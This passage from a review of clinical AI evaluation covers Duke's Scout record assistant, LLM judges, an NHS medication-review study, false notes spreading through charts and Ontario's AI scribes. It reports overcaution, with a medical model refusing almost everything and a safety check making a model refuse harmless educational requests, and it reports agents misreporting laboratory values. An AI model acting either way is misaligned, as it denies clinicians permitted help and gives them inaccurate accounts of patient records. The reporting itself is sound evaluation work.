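Participants found the work less demanding with Scout but rated their own performance slightly lower, although the graders did not rate it lower. Gao and colleagues suggest that people who find the information by hand become more familiar with the source material and so more confident. If so, some of the lower confidence with Scout is reasonable.

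### Most of the judge's flags were wrong

Gao and colleagues also checked Scout's outputs for the 70 charts using a modified version of VeriFact, with Stanford's prompts and GPT-4.1 as the LLM judge. The judge first compared each group of statements with the passages Scout had cited, then checked anything that seemed unsupported against the full documents. It flagged 27 hallucinations and 24 inaccuracies, and found neither in 47 of the outputs.

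The team then checked every claim by hand for five of the patients:

| Judge's verdict | Claims | Result of the manual check |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 170 | All supported |
| Unsupported | 17 | 11 supported by the chart, 6 not properly supported |

So about two-thirds of the flags were false alarms. Sometimes the judge missed evidence that Scout had cited correctly, and sometimes it flagged accurate paraphrases. In one explanation, it listed a patient's chronic gum disease among the conditions it could not verify, then wrote that the patient's problem lists confirmed the diagnosis.

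Two of the remaining six claims were true but lacked the right citation. The other errors came from relying on outdated information that newer notes contradicted, and from putting symptoms in the wrong category. Outdated claims are hard to catch by checking citations, because the link opens a real passage that matches the answer.

The reviewers found no fabricated claims, meaning claims with no related content in the chart. But a sample of 187 claims is too small to show that fabrication is very rare. If 1.6 per cent of all Scout's claims were fabricated, a sample this size would still contain none about one time in twenty (0.984¹⁸⁷ ≈ 0.05). The outputs averaged 37 claims each, so that rate would mean more than one fabrication for every two outputs. The true uncertainty is larger than this calculation shows because the claims came from only five patients.

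Stanford's checker used the same prompts with a different model, so false alarms may also have inflated its estimate for ChatEHR.

### What LLM judges catch and miss

Other judges also flag too many answers. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) compared a judge with clinicians on 72 answers to clinical questions. The judge flagged as unsafe all six answers that most of the clinicians considered unsafe, but those six made up only about a fifth of the answers it flagged.

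False alarms become a bigger problem as real errors become rarer. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took 193 correct runs by software agents in a simulated record system and made 416 copies, each with one deliberate error, such as a tenfold dose or the wrong patient. Six judges then assessed the originals and the copies separately. The main measure was

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of matching correct runs flagged

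A judge that flags every run or none scores 0. Judges given only the final answer scored about 0 and flagged 56 per cent of the correct runs. Judges given the full run, including the data the record system returned, scored 0.75 on average.

But even the strongest judge would produce mostly false alarms if only 1 per cent of runs had an error. In 1,000 runs, it would flag eight or nine of the ten faulty ones and about 26 correct ones, so a quarter of its flags would be right. If 5 per cent of runs had errors, 63 per cent of its flags would be right.

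The hardest errors to detect were values the agent had misreported, such as a laboratory result that differed from the record. Judges scored only 0.45 on these. Ghafouri reviewed 40 cases in which a judge had wrongly passed a run as safe, and in nine the judge's explanation acknowledged the contradiction. Ordinary software with fixed rules made different mistakes from the judges, catching every skipped laboratory check but none of the wrong drug, test or referral codes. Together, the software and a majority vote of the judges caught 97 per cent of all the errors.

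Judges are much worse at finding omissions than at finding added or altered content. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave judges pairs of clinical notes, one correct and one with a single error, and counted how often the flawed note got the lower score. Guessing would give a rate of 0.50. The rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered content, but 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Two more elaborate methods in *One note in three* (2026) caught 24.6 and 36.9 per cent of notes with an omission, and wrongly flagged 2.7 and 6.2 per cent of complete notes.

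The task is much easier if a person first decides what the text should contain. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians listed the key facts for each hospital patient, and several models voted on whether a summary included them. The models' verdicts closely matched those of a seven-physician panel, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect). This approach, like the reference sets for Stanford's automations, suits fixed tasks, including saved prompts, better than open-ended questions.

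*Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in health care, describes a test in which a judge's ratings of the overall quality of record summaries agreed closely with clinicians' ratings (an intraclass correlation of 0.818, where 1 is perfect). But a judge can give a summary a sensible overall score and still miss a wrong dose. Duke therefore uses its judge as a first screen and has people check a finding before reporting it as fact.

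### A search that failed after the check was in place

Duke's team found the first defect during testing in May 2026. Scout is supposed to answer only when it has evidence, and a software check enforced this, but the check ran at the wrong point:

1. The orchestrator sent a subagent to search the record.
2. The subagent began to return evidence, then failed partway through.
3. The software had scheduled its only evidence check for the end of the subagent's turn, and nothing checked again before Scout wrote its answer.
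4. Scout could therefore reach the writing stage without supporting evidence and, in principle, answer anyway.

The team moved the check to just before Scout writes the answer, so it now runs even if earlier steps have failed. They also added two automated tests that must pass before every release. The incident had shown that informal reports by email and chat took too long to sort, so they built an error-reporting form into Scout.

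The new tests confirm that Scout can't answer with no evidence at all, but they wouldn't catch a partial failure. If a search stopped after finding three of ten relevant notes, Scout would have some evidence, and an answer based on it could have a valid citation for every claim. The software would also need to confirm that each search had finished, or warn the clinician that one had not.

### Doses that did not add up

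Clinicians found the second defect in April 2026 while evaluating a prompt for hospital discharge summaries. The model occasionally misread doses written out in sentences and added them up incorrectly. In an invented example, if a note listed "metoprolol 50 mg in the morning and 25 mg at night, 75 mg total", a model that added all three numbers would report 150 mg a day, which is twice the real dose but still plausible for this heart drug. According to Yeh and colleagues, only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical documentation could spot the mistakes.

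A citation would help here only if the reader opened it and redid the calculation. The team instead told the model to copy medication information word for word and never to calculate doses. They added this rule first to the prompt under evaluation, then to the saved version, and then to the standing instructions that apply to every Scout request. The correction was in place by June, and no affected output had entered a patient's chart.

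This repair is weaker than the first because it relies on the model following an instruction. Zhang and colleagues instructed every model in their study to quote word for word. Claude Opus 5 always did so, but only 69 per cent of the quotations from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, passed the check. However, ordinary software can compare copied text with the source and block anything that differs. The clinician must now do any arithmetic, and can also get it wrong.

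### From the whole record to two years

Duke opened Scout to 8,306 eligible accounts on 9 July 2026. Users first had to complete a course of about 11 minutes. By 6 August, 2,635 people had used it for 80,465 tasks on 37,002 patients' records. Two-thirds of those people had started in the four weeks after the launch. About 92 per cent of the tasks were for direct patient care.

As use grew, the team changed how far back Scout searches. Until May, clinicians could select a patient's entire history with one click, and 31.7 per cent of that month's tasks did so. By July a two-year window had replaced this option, mainly because of cost. Searching the full history cost a median of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for a 30-day search. Clinicians can still search the whole record, but they have to enter the dates themselves.

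Several tasks in Duke's own trial need older information. The transplant template covers pregnancies, blood transfusions and earlier transplants, because these can leave a patient with antibodies that attack a donated kidney. A transfusion in 2019 would fall outside a two-year search. The psychiatry template covers whether at least two antidepressants have failed, and a patient may have tried the first one a decade ago. Recent notes often repeat old history, so Scout might still find these facts, but it would miss a detail that nobody has mentioned for two years.

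The trial ran while the one-click option was still available, so its completeness scores may not hold for someone who uses the two-year window without thinking about it. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's product page, *Meet Scout*, still advertises a search across "the entirety of a patient's medical record".

The financial case for the shorter window has also weakened. The median cost of a task fell to $0.09 in the month to 23 September, partly because models became cheaper. Duke could now make the full history the default for tasks that depend on it, such as transplant reviews, and keep the shorter window for questions about a current hospital stay.

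### Four stages for a saved prompt

Scout users can save a prompt, which Duke calls a SmartTask, and run it on other patients. By August there were 752 SmartTasks, and clinicians had run them 15,322 times. A faulty SmartTask can repeat the same mistake for many patients, so Duke asks for more evidence as more people use a SmartTask.

| Stage | Users | Evidence required | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|---|
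| Individual | 1 | No extra evidence; the user checks every output | The user |
| Trial | About 1 to 5 | More than 85% success for accuracy, completeness and relevance, on at least 5 patients | Local team |
| Limited launch | About 6 to 20 | At least 30 evaluated runs, including safety; verified results and teaching material | Local team, with central review |
| Duke Approved | Everyone eligible for that use | Continuing automated fact-checks, consistency checks and LLM-judge audits | Health system governance |

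Only two of the 752 prompts had completed health-system approval. The rest remained with individuals or small groups, which is appropriate for a prompt that suits one doctor's way of working. Yeh and colleagues say that nobody has independently validated the thresholds, and they did not test whether any of the requirements reduces errors.

The Duke team argues that clinicians should be free to write prompts as long as Scout logs every use, because restrictions had led people to keep prompts in personal documents. The logs also let the team find everyone who used a faulty prompt. But many clinicians don't save the prompts they reuse. Unsaved prompts that clinicians repeated word for word on different patients accounted for 21,346 tasks, more than saved prompts did, and the four approval stages don't cover them.

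### Whether five patients can establish 85 per cent

If "success" means that an output passes, a prompt tested on five patients has to pass all five, because four out of five is only 80 per cent. But a prompt with a true success rate of 55 per cent would still pass all five about 5 per cent of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Passing all five therefore rules out only success rates below about 55 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

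A team would need 19 passes in a row to show that the pass rate is above 85 per cent, by the same arithmetic and at the same confidence as CARE's minimum of 19 labelled documents. With 30 cases, it could allow one failure. Duke's limited launch requires 30 runs, which is enough if at most one fails, but Duke's published criteria do not set that limit. The table shows how often prompts of different quality would pass each test.

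| True success rate | Passes 5 out of 5 | At most 1 failure in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 70% | 17% | Under 0.1% |
| 85% | 44% | 5% |
| 95% | 77% | 55% |
| 99% | 95% | 96% |

A five-patient test exposes most prompts that fail half the time, so it is a reasonable first screen. It can't reliably distinguish a prompt that works 70 per cent of the time from one that works 95 per cent. These calculations also assume that the test patients resemble later ones, so a team that picks five straightforward charts will learn little about how the prompt handles a complicated one.

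The 85 per cent could instead refer to points on a scoring sheet. In an example from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Playbook Appendix of Tools*, a summary must contain 16 elements, and completeness is the share it includes. Five patients would provide 80 checks, but the checks aren't independent, and they all count equally. One element is the patient's code status, which tells staff whether to attempt resuscitation. A prompt that left it out every time could still score 15 out of 16, or 94 per cent.

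The playbook has a separate safety rule for errors like this. If an evaluator marks any run as "potential serious harm", the prompt should not spread further until the team understands and fixes the cause, however good its other scores are. This is a better safeguard than the 85 per cent threshold, but it works only if the error turns up during testing. An error that affects one run in fifty has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in five runs and a 45 per cent chance in 30.

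## Medication reviews by a language model on NHS records

Record assistants such as Scout report what is in the chart and leave the decision to the clinician, but a medication review has to end in a decision about whether to continue each drug, stop it, change its dose or add another. In England, GPs and pharmacists carry out structured reviews, mainly for people who have several illnesses and take many medicines. According to *Developing an AI-Assisted Tool That Identifies Patients With Multimorbidity and Complex Polypharmacy*, complex data, lack of time and the need to coordinate with other professionals make these reviews difficult.

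Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, had a language model review patients' medications using real records from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The model flagged every patient who had a problem, but it both identified all the problems and proposed the right action for only about a third of those patients.

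### What the model and the clinician saw

The records covered 2.1 million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. From a test set of 200,000, the researchers chose three groups of 100:

- patients who met at least one of ten prescribing safety indicators, which are rules for known dangers such as giving an anti-inflammatory painkiller to someone with a peptic ulcer
- patients who met none of the indicators but resembled the first group in age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent contact with their GP
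- other patients who met none, half of whom the model had flagged

They then excluded 23 patients because of poor data, which left 277.

The main model was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model from August 2025 that the team could run inside the secure system holding the records. It received each patient's coded history in date order, including diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and hospital stays. It had no free-text clinical notes or drug reference book, and it could not request more information. For each patient it returned a list of problems with the evidence for each, the probability that the patient needed an intervention, and a proposed intervention.

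One experienced clinician, who had not helped to build the system, graded every problem and intervention and noted anything the model had missed. The researchers had first looked for a standard in the records, but the review codes could not be used to identify who had needed a medication change. The rate of medication changes over the next three months was 30.8 per cent after reviews coded as finding a problem and 30.2 per cent after reviews coded as finding none.

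### From 206 patients to 71

The clinician found a problem that needed action in 206 patients. The model flagged all of them, a sensitivity of 100 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 98.2 to 100). It correctly left 59 of the other 71 unflagged, a specificity of 83.1 per cent (72.7 to 90.1).

| What the model had to get right | Patients, out of 206 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That the patient had a problem | 206 | 100% |
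| Every problem | 121 | 58.7% |
| Every problem and the intervention | 71 | 34.5% |

The paper's headline figure for fully correct answers is higher, at 46.9 per cent, or (71 + 59) / 277, because it includes the 59 patients for whom the right answer was to do nothing.

Detection is the easier test because the model can pass it by identifying one real problem. In 57 patients the model mixed real problems with wrong ones, and in another 28 everything it listed was right but it missed something. A yes-or-no flag would have hidden both kinds of error. A fully correct review requires every judgement to be right, which becomes less likely as the number of judgements grows. In *RxEval*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect with multiple-choice questions built from American hospital records. GPT-5 chose exactly the right medicines 69.2 per cent of the time when only one was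 correct, but 6 per cent when seven or more were.

The NHS model did much better on dangers that a fixed rule can describe. Among 52 patients in whom the clinician confirmed the danger behind an indicator, the model identified that danger in 43 and proposed the right action in 40. This test was easier because it covered only one problem per patient. Ordinary software can already find these cases, but the clinician thought about three in ten of the indicators' warnings needed no action.

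A partly correct answer could still be useful. Of the 121 interventions graded in cases where the model had listed the problems correctly, 46 were partly right and four were wrong. But a practice would have many answers to check, because the model flagged 46.3 per cent of patients who met none of the indicators.

### A judge who could see the answers

The clinician saw the model's answers while grading them, which probably made agreement more likely. A reviewer who checked the record without seeing them might have found problems that the model missed, so the perfect sensitivity is doubtful.

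To estimate this effect, the researchers ran the model ten times on each patient. It repeated its first verdict in 96.4 per cent of cases when it had flagged the patient, but in only 62.9 per cent when it had not. From these rates they calculated that the model would agree with its own first verdict for 87.8 per cent of patients, whereas the clinician agreed with it for 95.7 per cent. They treat the gap as the minimum effect of anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by an answer one has already seen. The gap is suggestive, but the true effect could be smaller, because a clinician can agree with the model more often than it agrees with itself even without anchoring. If a model flags a patient in seven runs out of ten, two runs will agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a doctor who always sees a problem will agree with 70 per cent of the runs.

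A single clinician can also be wrong. In one case the model recommended a statin for a woman with ischaemic heart disease. It was probably right, because British guidelines recommend statins for people with the disease. Normand and colleagues count the recommendation as an error because her estimated ten-year cardiovascular risk was 7.8 per cent, below the 10 per cent threshold for treatment. But that threshold is for people who do not yet have the disease.

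### What the failures looked like

The researchers found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them into five patterns.

| Pattern | Failures |
|---|---|
| Acting with too little information | 51 |
| Applying a guideline that did not suit the patient | 49 |
| Misunderstanding how the NHS delivers care | 30 |
| Getting a medical fact wrong | 25 |
| Choosing unsafe steps towards a sensible goal | 23 |

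The most dangerous failure was in the first group. A 76-year-old woman with heart failure and atrial fibrillation had recently started verapamil, which slows the heart but can worsen heart failure. The model recommended stopping it immediately. The warning was correct, but the drug was controlling her heart rate, and the clinician wanted safer alternatives discussed with a specialist first. A doctor reading the output would see a real prescription that conflicted with a real diagnosis. The only possible clue to the problem would be that the advice did not mention why she was taking the drug.

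In the second group, an 80-year-old woman with heart failure, kidney disease and severe frailty had stopped taking aspirin, a statin and two other heart drugs nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting all four. The clinician thought stopping them was appropriate end-of-life planning. A doctor who knew her would probably spot the mistake at once. The advice to restart four drugs together might make a doctor new to her case wonder why she had stopped them, but if the output listed only her heart disease as evidence, that doctor would have to open the record to learn how frail she was.

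Errors about how care works are often easier for an experienced reader to catch. One woman was prescribed ramipril tablets of 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg to make up her intended dose of 3.75 mg. The model called this a duplicate and recommended stopping the smaller one. A British pharmacist reading the output would see both strengths and recognise the arrangement. The prompt had warned the model that such prescriptions are common practice, so an instruction like the one Duke gave Scout about doses does not guarantee the right answer.

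A gap in the GP's record led to a more alarming recommendation. The record listed no insulin for a 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes, so the model recommended starting it urgently. She must already have been receiving insulin, probably through a hospital clinic, because people with type 1 diabetes cannot live long without it. The diagnosis therefore suggested that the record was incomplete.

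A reader who doesn't know a drug may not notice factual errors about it. Monomil XL is a British brand of isosorbide mononitrate, a medicine for angina. In three patients' reviews, the model variously described it as containing clopidogrel, as a calcium channel blocker and as an opioid. Each description would look plausible on its own, but ordinary software could catch all three errors by looking up the brand in a drug database.

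The last pattern concerns the order of steps in a plan. The model noted that a 27-year-old woman's contraceptive pill might work less well because of her severe obesity. It recommended stopping the pill before discussing alternatives, which would have left her without contraception in the meantime.

The model's probability score would be little help in any of these cases because it estimates whether the patient needs an intervention, not whether the proposed one is right.

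### Missing knowledge or missing context

The researchers classed 25 failures as factual and 153 as contextual, a ratio of about one to six. They conclude that giving models more medical knowledge would not fix most of the errors. However, some of the contextual failures could also be seen as gaps in knowledge. These include nine missed dangers, such as methotrexate without the folic acid that should go with it, and four recommendations to stop a drug abruptly when it needs tapering. Counting those 13 as factual would still leave nearly four contextual failures for each factual one.

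Some context, such as what a patient wanted from treatment, was missing from the input. In other cases the input included the relevant context, but the model did not use it. For example, a 95-year-old man's record listed two drugs of the same type, with a note that he was taking one only until the other came back into stock. The model still warned that he was taking both.

The prompt may have contributed too. It required the model to recommend a specific action that would resolve the problem directly, and it did not allow the model to refer the patient to a specialist without saying what needed to happen. One of its examples of a correct answer began "Stop verapamil immediately", nearly the same advice the model gave for the woman with heart failure. Normand and colleagues acknowledge that asking for decisive action may have encouraged overconfidence.

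A clinician also graded the harm that each failure could cause if someone followed the advice without checking it. The potential harm was none in 48.3 per cent of failures, mild in 43.5 per cent and moderate in 7.5 per cent. Only the verapamil case could have caused severe harm. These proportions may not carry over to emergency care, where there is less time to correct a wrong recommendation.

### Results by patient and by model

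The model did worse with more complicated patients. On a scale from 0 to 1 based on the clinician's grades, its average score fell from 0.83 for people taking up to four medicines to 0.65 for those taking 15 or more. Scores also fell with age and with the number of long-term conditions. But the three factors together explained only about 10 per cent of the variation, so a short medication list does not make the advice safe to accept unchecked. Changing the ethnicity stated in the record made almost no difference.

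The researchers compared models using an LLM judge and an answer key drawn from the clinician's comments. For patients with a problem, the score averaged two Dice coefficients (the overlap measure used in the Tokyo study), one for problems and one for interventions. The main model scored 0.459 at its medium reasoning setting and 0.435 at its high setting, where it raised more false alarms. A smaller model from the same family, gpt-oss-20b, scored 0.334. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 0.196, and MedGemma, a version with extra medical training, scored 0.239.

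This comparison favours gpt-oss-120b, because the clinician had commented on that model's answers. If another model found a genuine problem that neither gpt-oss-120b nor the clinician had mentioned, the judge would mark that finding wrong. This bias is less likely to explain the differences between runs of the same model. Across ten runs on the same patient, the main model's best and worst scores differed by 0.554 on average, so two doctors requesting a review of the same record could receive quite different advice.

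### Newer models and the same weakness

The team lost access to the NHS data in November 2025, and the follow-up studies use other material. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models, including all four from the NHS study, on questions about invented patients. Some questions came in pairs that differed in one detail, which changed whether a safety rule applied. For example, one rule requires a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol for older people whose kidney clearance is below 30 millilitres per minute, so a patient with a clearance of 52 does not need the reduction.

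| Model | Correct when the warning applies (%) | Correct when it does not (%) | Both questions in a pair correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6 | 77.9 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.4 | 42.6 | 29.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.0 | 55.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.0 | 35.3 | 21.3 |
| MedGemma 27B | 76.1 | 32.4 | 23.6 |
| Average of all 28 models | 57.7 | 37.1 | 20.0 |

Most models applied a warning more reliably than they withdrew it, which is consistent with the NHS failures where the model followed a guideline too rigidly. The model from the NHS study performed comparably to two newer commercial ones, so its age alone probably doesn't explain its results. Gemini 3.1 Pro's much higher scores suggest better models can reduce the problem.

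When models wrongly kept a warning, their explanations still mentioned the changed patient detail 85.6 per cent of the time. So a doctor who reads "clearance 52" in an explanation can't assume that the model used that value.

Real hospital records are difficult for newer models too. In the test by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 had the best result, selecting the complete set of correct medicines for 48.7 per cent of questions, compared with 21.7 per cent for the older GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5, and in one case chose enoxaparin, a form of heparin, for a patient with a recorded heparin allergy. Repeating the allergy list at the end of the prompt corrected 85.4 per cent of such errors. This simple change helps with overlooked facts but cannot supply context missing from the record.

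Narrowing the task may help. In *RxReduce*, Michaels, Evans and colleagues (2026) built a proof-of-concept tool that considers only whether a patient should stop taking acid-suppressing drugs. It reads clinical notes as well as diagnoses, and achieved an F1 score of 0.84. *MDIA* (2026) cites the NHS results to support a mandatory check of each drug against the patient's condition before the model writes a document. When its developers extended the check to every type of task, performance fell by 13.8 percentage points in a sample of 50 because the model began refusing harmless educational requests.

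No doctor used the model's advice to treat a patient in the NHS study, although *MDIA* describes it as a deployment. Pharmacists did not review the same coded records unaided, so nobody knows whether they would have done better with so little information. A retrospective test also can't show how many of the model's errors a doctor would stop. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a physician review of 1,469 consultations in Kenya, where clinics used a language model during care. The physicians found harmful recommendations in 115 consultations, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the clinicians' final notes.

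## When the record itself is wrong: false notes and notes written by AI

The NHS model recommended urgent insulin for a woman with type 1 diabetes because of a gap in her record. A record assistant can likewise mislead by accurately reporting a chart that is incomplete or wrong. Checking its answer against the chart, as VeriFact does, won't catch the error.

### How a mistake stays in the chart

Doctors often start today's note by copying yesterday's and changing what is new. An error in a sentence that nobody needs that day is copied with the rest, and each copy has a new date and signature. Software that gives more weight to recent notes will then give more weight to the error too.

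Problem lists go out of date because adding a diagnosis is easier than removing one. A doctor may enter "heart failure?" to explain why a patient needs a heart scan. If the scan is normal, someone still has to decide that the entry is wrong and delete it. Medication lists conflict because the hospital, the family doctor and the pharmacy may each keep their own, and a drug that the hospital stops can stay on the other two lists for months.

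Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, measured how often a doubtful diagnosis passes from a chart into a new summary. They used notes from 300 hospital admissions that predate language models. One model rewrote a passage in each record, then produced a second version that also mentioned an unsupported diagnosis as an open possibility. Another model summarised the hospital stay from each version. The researchers counted only the cases that the planted text could explain:

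propagation rate = admissions where only the altered record's summary mentions the diagnosis / all admissions tested

The rate for the main model, Google's Gemma-4-26B, was 24.6 per cent when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness and 16.1 per cent when it rarely does. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5 to 31.2 per cent. The summaries nearly always kept the diagnosis as a possibility and almost never presented it as confirmed.

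Even a diagnosis mentioned only as a possibility can lead to tests. A clinician reviewed 24 of the planted diagnoses and judged 14 to be unsupported. Seven of the 14 had reached the summary, and five of those would probably have led to unnecessary investigations or changed the patient's care. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the problem. The team used fairly small models that it could run on its own computers, so the rates may differ for the larger models in commercial products.

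### False advice in a discharge note

Some errors contradict medical knowledge, so a model could spot them without a second source. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested whether models catch such errors in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the team used real discharge summaries, each with one invented recommendation added, as well as health myths from Reddit and 300 short cases written by physicians. One altered summary advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk.

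With neutral wording, the models accepted 32 per cent of the false statements overall. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* gives the rates as 46.1 per cent for discharge notes and 8.9 per cent for Reddit posts. The "almost 47%" in some news stories comes from an interview with Girish Nadkarni, who co-led the study, in Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026).

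Both figures describe how often models accepted a false recommendation when the prompt had asked them to look for one. Science-Based Medicine, a website that reviews medical claims, quotes a neutral prompt that told the model to indicate whether a recommendation contained "any medically incorrect information". A record assistant usually receives no such instruction. It might let more errors through, or it might leave the bad advice out of a summary for lack of space, but the study did not measure either possibility.

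Confident clinical language may make models more likely to accept a claim, as Mount Sinai's researchers concluded, but their comparison between hospital notes and Reddit doesn't isolate the effect of style, because the two sets contained different claims. Doctors invented the hospital recommendations for the study, whereas the Reddit myths were already in circulation and the models' training data probably included refutations of them. When the researchers kept the claims the same and added a senior doctor's endorsement, acceptance rose only from 32 to 35 per cent.

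The average also hides large differences between models. The 20 models included versions of OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen, Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's model, according to *AI Models Believe Medical Misinformation on Social Media*. GPT-4o, released in 2024, accepted 10.6 per cent of false statements across all three kinds of text, while the very small Gemma-3-4B accepted up to 64 per cent. A medical model called MediPhi accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. (Mount Sinai's announcement mentions nine models and more than a million prompts. The journal commentary reprinted in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation* gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, as most reports do.)

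Newer models still have this weakness. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MedMisBench*, tested 11 model configurations, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions. When they added one false sentence that supported a wrong option, on average 51.5 per cent of previously correct answers became wrong. The rate was 36.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort and 65.0 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort, although Gemini had scored slightly higher on the original questions.

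The models did much better when they also saw a true statement supporting the right answer. Even with a false statement for every wrong option, only 18.7 per cent of correct answers changed, and the rate was below 10 per cent for the strongest commercial models. Some of the changes were also reasonable. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of the questions thought that adding the false sentence left the original answer correct in only 84.3 per cent. These were exam-style questions, so the rates don't apply directly to charts, but they suggest that retrieval should give the model conflicting entries as well as the one that best matches the question.

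Brief safety reminders also help somewhat. They cut potentially harmful choices from 16.6 to 10.1 per cent across 20 models in a later study led by Mount Sinai, according to *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026).

A reminder can do little about a false statement that is medically plausible. A model could recognise from general knowledge that the cold milk advice is wrong, but if a note gives the wrong drug at a normal dose, only the patient's prescriptions, another record or someone who was at the visit can show the mistake.

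### Twenty approved scribes in Ontario

AI scribes can introduce this kind of error when they draft consultation notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the Canadian province had approved 20 scribes for doctors and other health professionals to buy. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, tested the scribes by sending every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Medical professionals from two provincial health organisations assessed the resulting notes, and the Auditor later reviewed their comments.

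| Problem in the notes | Products, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented content | 9 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Key mental-health details missing in at least one test | 17 |
| Mental-health details wholly or partly missing in both tests | 6 |

Every product had at least one kind of error. Some notes included referrals or blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Others said "no masses found", although nobody discussed masses in the recording. This error is especially worrying because a later doctor might see no reason to examine the patient again.

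All the products processed the same two recordings, so a single drug name that was hard to make out could explain why 12 of them recorded a wrong drug. The result therefore does not show that 60 per cent of scribes' notes contain such an error. On the other hand, the vendors produced their notes offline. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but the Auditor warned that they could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result. The purchasing arrangement began in April 2025, so current versions may perform better or worse.

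The products could win approval despite these errors because accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 points, compared with 159 for a business presence in Ontario. The approved products averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. A vendor needed 371 points in total but had no minimum for accuracy, so it could have scored zero for accuracy and still qualified. Supply Ontario rejected the Auditor's call to give accuracy more weight, but agreed to set minimum scores in future.

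*If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, an article by doctors in Healthy Debate, argues that Supply Ontario's reliance on vendors' own information was a more significant finding than the hallucinations. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, considers the inaccuracies a manageable risk if buyers are disciplined and people review the notes. Ontario guidelines told doctors to review the notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. Supply Ontario has agreed to explore whether future contracts can require this confirmation.

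The doctor who saw the patient is the best person to check the note, because later readers did not hear the conversation. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which physicians reviewed notes without the source and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions.

### One mistake, two sources

If nobody catches a scribe's mistake, a record assistant can make it look better supported than it is. This example is invented:

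| Date | What happens | What the chart then contains |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | A doctor prescribes hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, for itching. The scribe writes "hydralazine 25 mg", a blood pressure drug, and the doctor signs the note. | One note with hydralazine and a prescription for hydroxyzine |
| 20 April | The patient goes into hospital. A record assistant's summary lists hydralazine and cites the March note. The admitting doctor pastes the summary into the admission note. | Two notes with hydralazine and a prescription for hydroxyzine |
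| 21 April | Another doctor notices the conflict and sees that two notes, signed by different colleagues, agree. | A new hospital order for hydralazine |

The citation on 20 April is valid, since hydralazine does appear in the March note. The second doctor has checked more than one source, but the admission note is a copy of the March note, so it adds no evidence. The patient may now needlessly receive a drug that lowers her blood pressure.

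Some simple arithmetic shows how much a copy can mislead. Suppose a note has a 5 per cent chance of naming the wrong drug. If a second, independent note had the same chance of making exactly the same mistake, the probability that both were wrong, given that they agreed, would be

0.05² / (0.05² + 0.95²) ≈ 0.3 per cent

A copy matches the original whether the original is right or wrong, so the probability of error stays at 5 per cent. A doctor who mistakes the copy for an independent source would underestimate that probability about 18-fold.

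This sequence is a possible mechanism, not a reported case. The Ontario tests show that scribes can record the wrong drug, and Liu and colleagues show that models can pass on a doubtful entry, but neither traced an error from a scribe's note to a patient's treatment.

*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes the closest documented case, in which a healthy man in his twenties in London was invited to an eye screening for people with diabetes. His record contained a summary by Annie, an AI tool that helps GP practices process incoming documents. He had been to hospital with tonsillitis around that time, but the summary described chest pain, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, and listed drugs and doses. It gave the sender's address as "Health Hospital" in "Health City".

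An NHS representative called the incident a one-off human error. A member of staff had spotted the mistakes and started correcting them, but then got distracted and saved the original version. The false diagnosis presumably triggered the invitation. A nurse questioned the diagnosis at a blood test the next day, and the patient told her that he did not have diabetes. The false AI summary entered his record and apparently affected what happened next, but no second model repeated it and no doctor is known to have treated him because of it.

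### Labels, conflicts and first entries

The entry's label, which stated that Annie had generated it, helped the London patient find the source of the error. Software can also use labels to select what a model reads. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues inserted AI-written summaries of earlier notes into the records. When these made up half of the text, an LLM judge rated the next model's summaries 0.47 points lower for accuracy, on a five-point scale, than when the added text was snippets copied from human notes. The difference is only about half the normal variation between two runs of the same model, but a measure of text similarity also fell for all seven models tested.

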